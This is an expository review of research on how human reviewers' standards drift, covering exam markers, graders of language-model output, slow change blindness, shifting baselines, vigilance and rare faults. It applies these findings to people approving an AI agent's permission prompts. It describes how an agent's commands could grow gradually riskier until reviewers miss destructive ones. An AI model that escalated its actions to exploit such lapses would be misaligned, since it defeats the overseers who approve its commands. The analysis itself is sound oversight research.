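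Evidence over longer periods is similarly mixed. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed markers of a national English-language exam from 2002 to 2014 and found that individuals' severity and consistency were not stable. By contrast, Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that drift in both directions changed students' final scores by less than one point. Measurement Inc. is a scoring company and has an interest in that result, but one would expect small net effects if markers drift in different directions.

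Markers' accuracy can change as well as their severity. In *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, Myford and Wolfe (2009) found that some markers' accuracy changed as scoring progressed. Re-marking can reveal this because it shows whether a marker's errors have become more scattered or have all moved in one direction.

None of these studies tested what happens when the material gets steadily worse. Markers usually see good and bad scripts mixed together, so their drift probably comes more from practice, tiredness or feedback than from a gradual decline in quality. They also have training and a written mark scheme to keep their standards consistent. A user approving an agent's commands may have neither, and the commands may become riskier as the task goes on.

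### Criteria drift in graders of AI output

People who grade the output of language models do much the same work as exam markers, but they often have to write the mark scheme themselves. Shankar and colleagues introduced the term "criteria drift" for what happened when developers did this, in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). The developers rapidly revised their criteria as they graded, and reading the outputs closely helped them decide what they wanted. ("Criteria" here means the qualities that a good output should have, which is different from the criterion in signal detection theory.)

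Much of this is learning, since a developer who finds an unexpected kind of error has good reason to add a rule against it. Shankar and colleagues compare this to teaching, where instructors often update a grading rubric as they mark more assignments and see common mistakes. The developers revised their criteria on purpose, so most of what they did isn't drift in the sense of a change nobody decided on.

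Even when a revision improves the criteria, outputs graded before and after it have been judged by different standards. Shankar and colleagues suggest asking people to reassess outputs after updating their criteria. People may have to do this more than once, because the criteria depended partly on the particular prompt and model and could change again if the model were replaced. It is also unclear whether criteria ever settle, though Shankar and colleagues acknowledge that their participants' criteria might have stabilized with another hour or two of grading.

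Because graders' standards depend on the particular outputs they see, those standards can also drift unintentionally. If a model's answers slowly got worse, graders who judged them against recent examples might start to accept weaker answers, and any system trained on their grades would learn the lower standard. Re-marking could distinguish this drift from deliberate revision. At the end, graders would score a sample of early outputs again without seeing their first grades, then try to match each changed grade to a revision they had made. Some unmatched changes would be ordinary inconsistency, which should go in both directions, but if most went the same way, the standard would have drifted.

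## Changes too slow to notice

Gino and Bazerman attributed their penny-jar results partly to approvers failing to notice a gradual decline. This differs from relaxing a standard, where a reviewer with a moving reference point sees each step and accepts it because it is small. A reviewer who has noticed nothing believes that the latest item is just like the first. Asking reviewers late in a series whether the items have changed would help to distinguish the two explanations.

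Most of the evidence that people miss slow changes comes from experiments on the senses and surveys about fish stocks and the weather, rather than from studies of reviewers.

### The smallest change people can detect

A difference threshold is the smallest change in a stimulus that a person detects at least half the time. In the nineteenth century, the German physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber found that for many senses this threshold is a roughly constant proportion of the starting level:

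ΔI/I = k

Here, I is the starting intensity, ΔI is the smallest increase the person can detect, and k is a constant. If k is 5% for weights held in the hand, someone holding 100 grams can just detect an extra 5 grams, but someone holding 200 grams needs an extra 10.

Suppose an experimenter makes a 100-gram weight 4% heavier fifteen times, and a person compares each weight only with the one before. Every step is below the threshold for noticing a difference, but the final weight is 1.04¹⁵ ≈ 1.80 times the original.

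| Step | Weight (grams) | Increase over the last weight | Increase over the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 104.0 | 4.0 g (4%) | 4% |
| 5th | 121.7 | 4.7 g (4%) | 22% |
| 10th | 148.0 | 5.7 g (4%) | 48% |
| 15th | 180.1 | 6.9 g (4%) | 80% |

The steps get larger because people can miss a larger increase when the weight is heavier. The moving reviewer in the earlier example allowed the same 2 points each time, so their limit rose steadily, but under Weber's law it would rise faster and faster. Anyone who picked up the original weight again would notice the difference at once, since 80% is sixteen times the threshold.

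The person may still notice some of the fifteen steps, because the threshold is only the change people detect half the time, and they sometimes detect smaller ones. If the person had even a 20% chance of noticing each step, they would miss all fifteen only about 3.5% of the time. A long series needs much smaller steps to escape notice completely. But a person who noticed one step would learn only that the weight had risen by 4%, and they might not mind.

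Weber's law is a weak analogy for judging conduct, mainly because departures from a rule have no single measured intensity. Nobody can say whether deleting a remote branch is twice or fifty times as serious as deleting a local one, so there is no I to put into the formula. The law also fails near the bottom of a sense's range, where a reviewer's series often begins. An item that follows the rules has a departure of zero, so any increase is infinitely large as a proportion.

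Reviewers can also use memory, written records and categories to compare cases. Shuttle engineers measured O-ring damage in thousandths of an inch, so they didn't have to rely on perception to tell one flight from the next. A programmer can notice that a command says "remote" instead of "local" without judging how much worse that is. Weber's law would apply only if a reviewer worked from a general impression and compared it only with the previous one.

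### Slow changes in plain view

People can also miss changes they would easily detect if they were looking in the right place. Change blindness is the failure to notice a large change in a scene, and psychologists used to produce it by hiding the moment of change behind a blink or a blank screen. Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000), in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, showed that people can miss a change without any such interruption if it happens gradually.

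Participants searched photographs for a single change. In one experiment an object appeared or vanished, and in the other something changed color. Some watched the change happen gradually over 12 seconds. Others saw the original photograph, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and then the altered photograph. A third group saw only one version and guessed what might change. Nine more people saw the two versions swap instantly.

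| How the change happened | Object changes located | Color changes located |
|---|---|---|
| Instantly | 97% | 92% |
| Gradually, over 12 seconds | 64% | 31% |
| During a blank screen | 57% | 41% |
| Not shown, so people guessed | 16% | 20% |

Guessing inflates these figures. If people who saw nothing guessed as well as the guessing group, the gradual group noticed only about 14% of the color changes. Changes to large areas were no easier to find than changes to small ones.

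Surprisingly, people found more color changes when a blank screen hid the moment of change than when the color changed gradually in view. Simons and colleagues suggest that people watching a gradual change assume it will catch their eye, while people who expect an interruption memorize the scene. Each group had only 12 people and the difference was barely significant, so the explanation is tentative. But one participant in a pilot study reached the same conclusion unprompted, and studied the start of each clip before shutting their eyes until the end.

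Later experiments found even lower detection rates. In *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli* (2024), Frey, Koenig and colleagues analyzed data from 923 people who each watched one 20-second cartoon scene online. A large area in the middle, such as a car or a floor, changed color over 16 seconds, and one to three other things changed within a second. Participants, who had been told to look for changes, reported 44% of the quick changes but only 12% of the slow ones.

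The detection rate depended on how different the colors were. Almost nobody noticed yellow turning to orange, but about a quarter of viewers noticed blue turning to yellow. To check that yellow and orange weren't too similar to tell apart, Frey and colleagues took three scenes in which no viewer had noticed the slow change and made the color change quickly. Nearly 80% of a new group noticed. Because they picked the scenes with the lowest detection rates, the gap between 0% and 80% is an extreme case.

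The quick changes might have distracted people from the slow one, so another experiment used only slow changes. Viewers still noticed only 2.3% of them. More meaningful changes may be slightly easier to notice. Frey and colleagues cite an experiment in which only 15% of viewers noticed a face slowly changing its expression.

### What viewers remember of the beginning

People can miss a slow change when they don't compare the present scene with an accurate memory of the first one. Hollingworth and Henderson (2004), in *Sustained change blindness to incremental scene rotation*, tested this by rotating the view of a scene one degree at a time. Viewers often came to treat a clearly different view as the original. When the picture returned to the original view in a single step, people who had missed the slow rotation reliably noticed the jump back.

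This is the closest visual equivalent of a moving reference point. The viewers' memory had updated with the rotation without their noticing, so the original view looked like the change. A reviewer whose standards had drifted in the same way might mistake a reminder of the original rules for a new, stricter policy.

Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024), in *Memory representations during slow change blindness*, looked more closely at what viewers retain. After a slow color change, the researchers covered the scene, then showed it again with the changed area in its first color, its last color or another one. Viewers had to say whether the area matched what they had seen just before the cover appeared.

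When the cover was plain gray, people were more likely to say "same" to the last color than to the first. When the cover was a detailed picture, which disrupts short-lived visual memory, they accepted the first and last colors about equally often. They were much less likely to accept a completely different color, so they weren't just guessing. In another experiment, the area stayed one color throughout. After the detailed cover, people accepted a similar color that had never appeared in the video about as often as the real one.

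Frey and colleagues conclude that viewers' precise memory was quickly overwritten, while their longer-lasting memory was too coarse to reveal the change. In the experiment that asked directly about the slow change, 96.6% of 417 people had not noticed it, even though an earlier question had just drawn their attention to the area.

Even people with a coarse memory of how something started should notice a large enough change. Frey and colleagues predict that people would notice a slow change between two very different colors, because a coarse memory is enough to tell them apart. If people missed that change too, the cause would be a failure to compare what they remembered with what they saw. Similarly, a reviewer with only a rough memory of the original standard might miss a moderate change but still notice when an agent that began by editing text files starts deleting databases.

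None of these viewers had to accept or reject anything, and nothing depended on their answers. Reviewers give a verdict on each item, which ought to make them examine it more closely than the viewers examined a patch of color in a cartoon. Reviewers may also see other work between items, so they have to rely on memory more than someone watching a continuous video. The experiments show that people can overlook a large gradual change while searching for changes, but they don't show how often this happens to reviewers.

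### Shifting baselines

Over longer periods, people may fail to see a change because they never knew the original state. In 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued that his own profession had this problem, which he called "shifting baseline syndrome". Each generation of scientists took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured losses from there. By the time the next generation began, the stocks had shrunk, and the new scientists took the smaller stocks as normal. Older accounts of huge catches seemed to them like mere anecdotes.

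Suppose a fish stock falls by 40% during each of three scientists' consecutive careers. Each scientist measures a 40% loss, but by the end only 0.6³ ≈ 22% of the fish are left, a total loss of 78%. All three may have measured accurately and remembered everything they saw.

Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues looked for this pattern in 2005 among 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had declined steeply over 60 years. They asked the fishers which species and fishing sites had once been abundant or productive but were now depleted. Old fishers named five times as many species and four times as many sites as young fishers did.

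Young fishers could give shorter lists only because they have seen less, without believing that the sea has always been this empty. *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*, a study in Brazil, gives clearer evidence of a mistaken baseline. It reports that 73% of older beach-seine fishers, who haul nets in from the shore, recognized one shark species as overexploited, while beginners believed it was naturally rare in the area.

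Another problem is that surveys often ask about a fisher's best day, and older fishers have had more days on which to make a record catch. Mongabay's *Shifting baselines in Cabo Verde after 50 years of declining fish stocks* (2024) describes interviews with more than 150 fishers and fishmongers in a place where official catch records covered only one beach. Fishers aged 50 or over recalled a median best-ever catch of 200 kilograms, and the differences between age groups were pronounced. Even if every year had offered the same chances, someone with 35 years' experience would have had a better best day than someone with 5 years about 88% of the time (35 out of 40). A large gap in catch size is therefore better evidence of decline than the fact that older fishers did better.

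### Forgetting and turnover

*Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery* points out that shifting baselines can arise within one person's life or across generations. A person can forget what conditions used to be like, but the baseline can also shift without anyone forgetting, when the people who knew the original conditions retire and are replaced by newcomers who never saw them.

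The second process corresponds to turnover among reviewers. New reviewers learn what is acceptable partly from what their colleagues have recently approved. An engineer who joined NASA's reviews in late 1985 would have found O-ring erosion already accepted as a normal part of flight. If each of four successive reviewers accepts departures up to 20% larger than those accepted when they arrived, the limit more than doubles (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07), even if no reviewer's own limit changes after they start.

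Tests of individual reviewers would miss a standard that falls as reviewers are replaced. If an exam board asked each marker to re-mark scripts from their own first month, every marker could give the same marks as before even though the board's standard had fallen. To detect the fall, the board would need scripts with marks agreed before any of the current markers arrived.

But people can know about conditions they never experienced. Active lobster fishers in the Gulf of Maine dated the "natural" state of their waters to about a decade, on average, before they started fishing. Perhaps they heard about it from older fishers. Turnover should do less damage where experienced reviewers train new ones or where good records survive.

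### How common are shifting baselines?

Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, gathered 73 studies from 30 countries, with 77 measures of how people of different ages perceived their environment. In 55 of the 64 measures with a clear direction (86%), older people had the higher baseline, meaning they remembered better conditions or perceived more change. The other nine showed the opposite, mostly without statistical significance.

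The size of the difference varied widely. In an Alaskan study, the share of people who thought their water had become worse or scarcer was over 70% lower among younger generations than older ones. Other studies found almost no difference.

The 86% figure reflects only the direction of each difference, so a tiny difference in a small survey counts as much as a large difference in a big one. Soga and Gaston chose this method because the studies were too varied to combine more precisely. They rated the studies' average quality at 2 out of 5. Publication bias probably also raised the figure, especially for fisheries, where researchers often set out to find age differences. Among studies of natural resource depletion, most of which concerned fisheries, 22 of 23 measures showed higher baselines among older people, compared with 24 of 31 for climate change.

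Older people may also remember the past as better than it was. Soga and Gaston doubt that this explains much, because nearly all the studies took place where the environment was deteriorating. But if conditions have worsened for decades, older people should report more change because they have lived through more of it. The difference between their reports and those of younger people therefore doesn't, on its own, show that younger people are wrong about what is normal.

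All 73 studies compared people of different ages at a single time, and none followed the same people for years. The synthesis is therefore fairly good evidence that older and younger people start from different baselines, but it provides very little evidence about whether one person's baseline drifts, which is what matters for a programmer who approves commands all afternoon.

### How quickly unusual weather becomes normal

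In 2019, Frances Moore and colleagues used Twitter posts from the United States to estimate how quickly people's idea of normal weather changes. People posted more about the weather when temperatures were unusual for the time of year, but the increase shrank once such temperatures had recurred for several years. This pattern suggested that people compare current temperatures with the weather of roughly two to eight years ago.

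A baseline that follows a few years behind can hide a trend of any length. If temperatures rise by r degrees a year and people compare each year with the one L years earlier, the change they perceive is always

r × L

If the climate warms by 0.03°C a year and people's sense of normal lags five years behind, each year seems 0.15°C warmer than normal, even after 50 years, when the total rise is 1.5°C. The same arithmetic applies to a reviewer who compares each item with the one L places back. If quality declines steadily by r per item, the reviewer will notice only if r × L is larger than the smallest difference they can detect. The decline is therefore easier to miss when it is slower or the reviewer's memory is shorter.

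The posts also showed that unusual temperatures kept worsening people's moods after they had stopped remarking on the weather, so their sense of what was worth mentioning had changed more than their feelings. Reviewers might also stop commenting on departures from a standard they still dislike, as some people at NASA seem to have done with the shuttle's foam losses.

People appear to judge a trend partly by events that stand out from it. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* analyzes 1,605 survey responses comparing 2022 with earlier years. Record-breaking heat days made people rate daytime heat that year as more severe but had no significant effect on their ratings of floods, hurricanes or wildfires. Ten extra record days raised the heat rating only slightly, by less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale.

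### A lake that freezes or doesn't

How a trend is displayed can also affect how much change people perceive. In experiments published in 2025, Grace Liu and colleagues showed some people a climate trend as a temperature curve and others an equivalent trend as a yes-or-no record, such as whether a lake had frozen each winter. People who saw the yes-or-no record thought the climate had changed more. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the impression of a sudden shift that such a record creates.

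An example shows how this could happen. Suppose that winter temperatures average −3°C, with a standard deviation of 1.5°C, and that a lake freezes whenever the winter average is below −1°C. The lake freezes in about 91% of winters. If the average gradually rises to 0°C, the lake freezes in only about 25%. Large swings from year to year make the rise harder to see on a temperature graph, but the lake's record changes from mostly frozen winters to mostly open ones, and people can easily see a turning point between them.

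The yes-or-no record contains less information than the curve, and the turning point is partly an illusion because the warming was gradual. The record may still help people who would otherwise see no change. A reviewer might struggle to tell whether an agent's commands had become riskier over a session, but easily see that none of the first forty had affected anything outside the project folder and that six of the last ten had.

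This works only if the line between "yes" and "no" stays fixed, as the freezing point of water does. But an organization can change what it counts as a "yes", as NASA did when it stopped treating O-ring erosion as an anomaly.

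## Watching for rare faults: vigilance and prevalence

A reviewer may start to approve more faulty items even though the items haven't changed. Two well-studied causes are long watches and rare faults, and a programmer who answers hundreds of mostly harmless permission prompts faces both. People detect fewer rare signals as a watch goes on, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Rarity makes people more lenient in some experiments and stricter in others.

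### Two hours in front of a clock

The psychologist Norman Mackworth published the first major laboratory studies of long watches in 1948. People spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank clock face in regular steps, and had to report whenever it jumped two steps at once. They caught about 85% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and slightly under 75% in each later half-hour. Other researchers have since found declines within five minutes.

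According to Klein and Feltmate, Mackworth could reduce or remove the decline by interrupting people with a telephone call, giving them a half-hour break or telling them how well they were doing. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. A telephone call gives little rest, so people whose performance had declined could probably still see the double jumps. The call may have made them more willing to report one, or it may have brought their attention back to the clock.

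### Lost sensitivity, a higher criterion or lapses?

Psychologists used signal detection theory to investigate which of these changes had occurred, but their answers conflicted from the start. In 1963, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that watchers had raised their criterion. That year, Jane Mackworth and a colleague used another version of the clock test and concluded that watchers had lost sensitivity.

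By 1977, John Swets had reviewed about 30 more studies and found that a higher criterion almost always explained part of the decline and often all of it. Raja Parasuraman found that sensitivity fell only on watches where items came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. But a 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that sensitivity also fell on many other kinds of watch.

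Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that many of these losses of sensitivity only appeared because the tasks were so easy that people made almost no false alarms. They asked people to watch for the names of four-legged animals, and also showed one group some misleading words, which were names of animals without four legs. Sensitivity seemed to fall when they analyzed all the responses together, but when they compared only the targets with the misleading words, the loss disappeared and the rise in the criterion remained. Fraulini disputed the argument in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson et al* (2017), and Klein and Feltmate agree that Thomson, Besner and Smilek ignored much of the older research.

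A better method is to vary the signal's strength and plot how often people report it at each strength, which gives a psychometric curve. The invented figures below show how three changes would affect a reviewer who sees faults of four sizes.

| | Slight faults reported | Moderate faults reported | Serious faults reported | Blatant faults reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the series | 16% | 50% | 84% | over 99% |
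| Late, with a higher criterion | 2% | 16% | 50% | 98% |
| Late, with lower sensitivity | 31% | 50% | 69% | 93% |
| Late, with a fifth of items approved unread | 13% | 40% | 67% | 80% |

A reviewer whose criterion has risen still catches nearly all the blatant faults. Someone who approves a fifth of the items unread misses a fifth of the faults of every size. When sensitivity falls, the detection rate rises less steeply with the size of the fault, because the reviewer has more trouble telling a slight fault from a serious one.

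McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, applied this method to 99 young adults and found evidence of all three changes. Later work supports the higher criterion and the lapses but mostly not the loss of sensitivity. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms* reports no change in sensitivity among 553 people on a different task. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* reports decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity among 356 people tested under conditions meant to encourage one.

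The commentary on the 553-person study suggests that McCarley and Yamani's result was different because their task required people to remember the standard, and that memory may have become less precise over time. A reviewer with this problem would make more mistakes in both directions, whereas drift usually means a steady loosening of the standard.

These tasks mostly involve spotting a small visual difference, which is not much like reviewing. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley analyzed the answers of 180 people on a task closer to reviewing. The participants imagined that they were cybersecurity officers. Every 1.5 seconds, they saw a set of four three-digit readings and judged whether the set as a whole pointed to malicious activity. About a fifth of the sets did.

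The detection rate fell by only about one percentage point between the first and last four minutes of a 12-minute watch. Lapses rose from about 5% of trials to 7%, but people became slightly better at estimating the average of the readings. The watch was short and the signals weren't very rare, so the result doesn't rule out a larger decline over an afternoon. But it suggests that the decline in Mackworth's laboratory is a poor guide to how quickly reviewers tire.

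Permission prompts also differ from all of these tasks in that they stay on the screen until the programmer answers. In most vigilance tasks, an item disappears whether or not anyone has looked at it, and people report "no fault" by doing nothing. A permission prompt allows time for a careful look, but a programmer who has stopped looking must still press a button, and "approve" is the one that lets the work continue.

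### Rare targets are easier to miss

People can miss rare targets more often even when they haven't been watching for long. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported that people searching for a target missed it more often when few displays contained one, a pattern called the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that lower prevalence alone has raised miss rates from about 10% to 30% or 40%.

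Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Targets were present about half the time in one condition and usually 2% to 5% of the time in the other. When targets were rare, people's criterion was higher by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large difference, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

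Wolfe and a colleague later proposed that rarity affects two decisions, so that people demand more evidence before they call something a target and also give up searching sooner. A programmer who rarely finds anything wrong might likewise stop reading a long script halfway through and never reach a faulty line near the end.

Studies have also found the prevalence effect in professionals, including newly trained airport screeners looking for threats in luggage and radiologists looking for breast cancer. Some researchers found it by adding known positive cases to clinicians' ordinary work, so it isn't confined to artificial tests. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices, though other experiments suggest that professionals' criteria shift less.

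### When missing most faults is the best policy

These misses look like carelessness, but a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should miss more faults when faults are rare. Let p be the share of items that are faulty. Let L be the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the reviewer's impression of an item would be if the item were faulty than if it were sound. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the item is faulty are

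L × p/(1 − p)

If a missed fault and a false alarm are equally costly, the reviewer should reject the item when these odds are above 1, which means when

L > (1 − p)/p

At 50% prevalence, the reviewer should reject any item that looks more like a faulty one than a sound one. At 1%, there are 99 sound items for every faulty one, so the reviewer should reject an item only if its appearance is more than 99 times as likely in a faulty item as in a sound one.

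To find how many faults this rule catches, suppose that impressions of sound and faulty items follow two normal curves of equal width, whose centers are d′ standard deviations apart. An impression x standard deviations above the midpoint between the centers has a likelihood ratio of e^(d′x). The best criterion is therefore

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

The reviewer then catches a share Φ(d′/2 − c) of the faults, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. With d′ = 2 and p = 1%, the criterion c is 4.60/2 = 2.30, and the reviewer catches Φ(−1.30), or about 10%, of the faults.

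If a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm, the required likelihood ratio becomes (1 − p)/(kp). The table shows the best policy for several cases with d′ = 2.

| Share of items that are faulty | Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Likelihood ratio needed to reject | Faults caught | Sound items rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | equal | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | equal | 9 | 46% | 1.8% |
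| 1% | equal | 99 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 10 times | 9.9 | 44% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 100 times | 0.99 | 84% | 16% |

Among 10,000 items with 100 faults, a reviewer who kept the criterion that was best at 50% prevalence would miss about 16 faults and reject about 1,570 sound items. With the best criterion for 1% prevalence, they would miss 90 faults and reject about five sound items. That is about 95 mistakes in all, only slightly fewer than the 100 they would make by approving everything unread.

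People in search experiments don't usually go that far. Someone who misses 10% of targets at 50% prevalence, and has a 10% false alarm rate, has a d′ of about 2.6. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, that person should miss about 45% of targets at 5% prevalence and nearly 60% at 2%, which is more than the 30% to 40% that Caruso and colleagues mention. Searchers may be slow to adjust, or they may consider a miss worse than a false alarm.

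For many reviewers, missing a fault is much worse than raising a false alarm. Refusing a harmless command delays a programmer by a minute or so, while approving a destructive one might destroy days of work. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and 1% of commands are destructive, the best policy is to refuse one harmless command in six. About 19 out of 20 refusals will then be false alarms, which few people would tolerate for long.

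Better information would help reviewers more than a stricter attitude. If they could tell sound commands from faulty ones with a d′ of 4 instead of 2, they would catch about 80% of the faults at 1% prevalence and refuse fewer than one sound command in a thousand, even if they treated missing a fault and refusing a sound command as equally bad. A prompt that showed a command's effects as well as its text might raise their d′.

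A higher criterion is therefore reasonable if faults really have become rarer and the reviewer has properly weighed the consequences of errors. This rise depends on how common faults are, whereas the shift produced by a moving reference point depends on whether each item resembles the last.

### When rare faults make people stricter

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found the opposite effect. In their first experiment, 21 students judged whether each of 1,000 dots was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue. For some of the students, the share of blue dots fell gradually after the first 200 dots, from half to 6%. These students began to call dots blue that they had previously called "not blue". Students who saw the same mixture throughout did not change.

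Levari and colleagues named this prevalence-induced concept change. They tried to prevent it by telling people that blue dots would definitely become rarer, instructing them to be consistent, and paying them for consistency, but people still widened their idea of blue.

The same thing happened with faces that looked more or less threatening and, in the experiment closest to reviewing, with research proposals. Participants acted as members of an ethics board and decided whether to allow each of 240 proposed studies. When unethical proposals became rarer, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

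In one experiment, Levari and colleagues made blue dots rare gradually for some people and suddenly for others, and both groups widened what they counted as blue. The standard could therefore move without small steps. The experiment doesn't fully test whether gradual and abrupt change affect drift differently, because it changed how common the blue dots were instead of leading people step by step towards one unacceptable item.

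In another experiment, more relevant to drift, blue dots became more common instead of rarer, and people became less likely to call a borderline dot blue. A series that is slowly getting worse also contains a growing number of faults by the original standard. If reviewers responded in the same way, they would narrow their idea of a dangerous command just as dangerous commands became more common. This result fits the central claim about drift better than the penny-jar experiments do, and the data are public. But the experiment used colored dots, and the result concerns borderline cases, not blatant ones.

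This may happen because people judge an item partly by its rank among the items they have seen lately. Albrecht and Spektor describe this explanation in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* and cite a later experiment by Levari that supports it. The effect shrank or vanished when the rarer category also came to include more extreme examples, so that borderline items kept their relative position.

Attempts to find concept change elsewhere have had mixed results. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults* reports a weaker effect in older people than in younger ones, for both colors and ethical judgments. In 2024, Clearer Thinking published a failed replication of an experiment in which young women judged whether pictured bodies were overweight. In the original, women called more borderline bodies overweight as thin bodies became more common. The replication had 201 participants, against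 419 in the original, and the design showed very few bodies in the range where judgments were most likely to change. Clearer Thinking therefore did not treat the failure as strong evidence against concept change.

### Feedback changes the direction

In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) noticed that the experiments with opposite results also differed in whether people learned if each answer was right. They had the same people judge dots with and without this feedback, and analyzed results from 51 people. In each condition, half of the first 200 dots were blue, as were only 10% of the next 400.

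After blue dots became rare, people called fewer dots blue than before if they received feedback, and more if they did not. Their sensitivity hardly changed in either condition, so the difference was in their criterion. A second experiment, in which 48 people classified shapes as rounded or bumpy, gave similar results, except that concept change did not appear in people who had done the feedback condition first.

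Lyu and colleagues suggest that people try to correct different things depending on whether they get feedback. Someone without feedback notices that they keep answering "not blue", suspects that they have become too reluctant to say "blue", and says it more often. Someone with feedback can see their mistakes, which are mostly false alarms when blue dots are rare, so they say "blue" less often.

With feedback, people also failed to report some of the bluest dots when blue was rare. A higher criterion for calling a dot blue should mostly affect borderline dots, so something else may have contributed, such as answering too quickly. People responded about 30 milliseconds faster when blue dots were rare.

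Albrecht and Spektor's results with a small neural network fit the same pattern. They trained it with feedback, in the form of correctly labeled examples, then tested it on a series in which one category was rare. It identified only 61% of the items in the rare category but nearly all of those in the common one. A system that learns by reducing its errors tends to favor the common answer, as the best policy in the earlier calculation does.

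In a follow-up using real medical images, *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals to pick out blast cells, abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukemia. When prevalence fell from 50% to 20%, both groups' criteria rose with feedback, though the professionals' rose less. Without feedback, neither group's criterion changed significantly.

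The follow-up therefore supports only half of the earlier result. Feedback made people more lenient about rare faults, but they didn't become stricter without it. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, similarly found only a weak, statistically insignificant move towards concept change without feedback. Caruso and colleagues found that rare targets raised the criterion in visual search even without feedback, and that feedback on every answer made the shift larger.

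Knowing that faults are rare can have the same effect as feedback. Lyu and colleagues' 2025 paper cites experiments in which people who were told how common targets were became more reluctant to report rare ones, even without feedback on their answers. In the blood-cell experiment, professionals who began without feedback were already reluctant to report blast cells, perhaps because they rarely see such cells at work.

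People can also carry a criterion learned in one setting into the next. Some novices in the blood-cell experiment began with images with feedback, ending with a run in which blast cells were rare. They then went straight to images without feedback, half of which showed blast cells. Their criterion stayed high (about 0.9) and showed no sign of falling over 120 images. Similarly, a programmer who has learned from routine tasks that nearly every command is safe might carry that leniency into a risky task.

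### Reviewers who seldom learn that they were wrong

People who approve an agent's actions don't clearly fit either of Lyu and colleagues' conditions. Nobody tells them after each approval whether it was right, which suggests they would behave like people without feedback. But when a command runs and nothing visibly goes wrong, they may treat that as feedback that they were right to approve it. That feedback is misleading if the command deleted a backup that nobody will need until next month.

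False feedback can shift people's criterion. Schwark and colleagues told people in a search task that they had missed targets when they hadn't. They then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms. Kunar and colleagues exaggerated the number of misses in a mammogram task and got a similar result. If people become stricter when they believe they are missing faults, false reassurance should make them more lenient. An experiment could test this by telling some reviewers that their wrong approvals were correct and comparing them with reviewers given accurate feedback or none.

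Reviewers also discover wrongful refusals more easily than wrongful approvals. When a programmer refuses a harmless command, the task stalls and the agent may explain why it needed the command, but a programmer who approves a harmful command may never find out. The mistakes reviewers see are therefore mostly false alarms, which, in Lyu and colleagues' explanation, makes people more reluctant to report a fault. In the laboratory, the mistakes people saw were mostly false alarms because targets had become rare. A reviewer whose misses are hidden could see the same pattern when faults are as common as ever, and become more lenient without good reason.

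## Repeated security warnings and hospital alerts

Computer users and doctors have been answering something like permission prompts for decades. A security warning or drug alert interrupts their work, usually turns out not to matter, and disappears with one click. People who dismiss these messages seldom find out whether they were right, and the same is true of people who approve an agent's commands.

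### Habituation and how it differs from a new standard

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a stimulus that recurs without consequence. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) attribute it to an unconscious comparison. The brain forms a model of a stimulus at the first encounter and responds less to later stimuli that match it. The response partly recovers after a break from the stimulus, because the model fades, and it also returns when the stimulus looks different. Vance and colleagues distinguish habituation from habit, a learned action triggered by a cue, such as clicking "OK" whenever a box appears. Someone can have both, and click by habit on a box they no longer look at.

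Neither is a considered change of standard. A doctor who reads new evidence and decides that two drugs are safe together at low doses has changed their standard and can explain why. A habituated doctor would still call a combination dangerous if a colleague asked about it, but doesn't notice that the alert on the screen is about that combination. This is more like the attentional lapses in the signal detection example than a shift in criterion, so a break or an alert that looks different should help.

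### Five days in a brain scanner

In an early brain imaging study by Anderson, Vance and colleagues, activity in visual processing areas dropped dramatically after only the second exposure to a warning. Schneier (2015) quotes the study's abstract in *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*.

That study couldn't show whether the response came back, so Vance and colleagues scanned 15 people at the same time each day for five consecutive days while tracking their eyes. Each day, participants saw 40 security warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how severe each one was. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the rest appeared in four versions, with a symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom.

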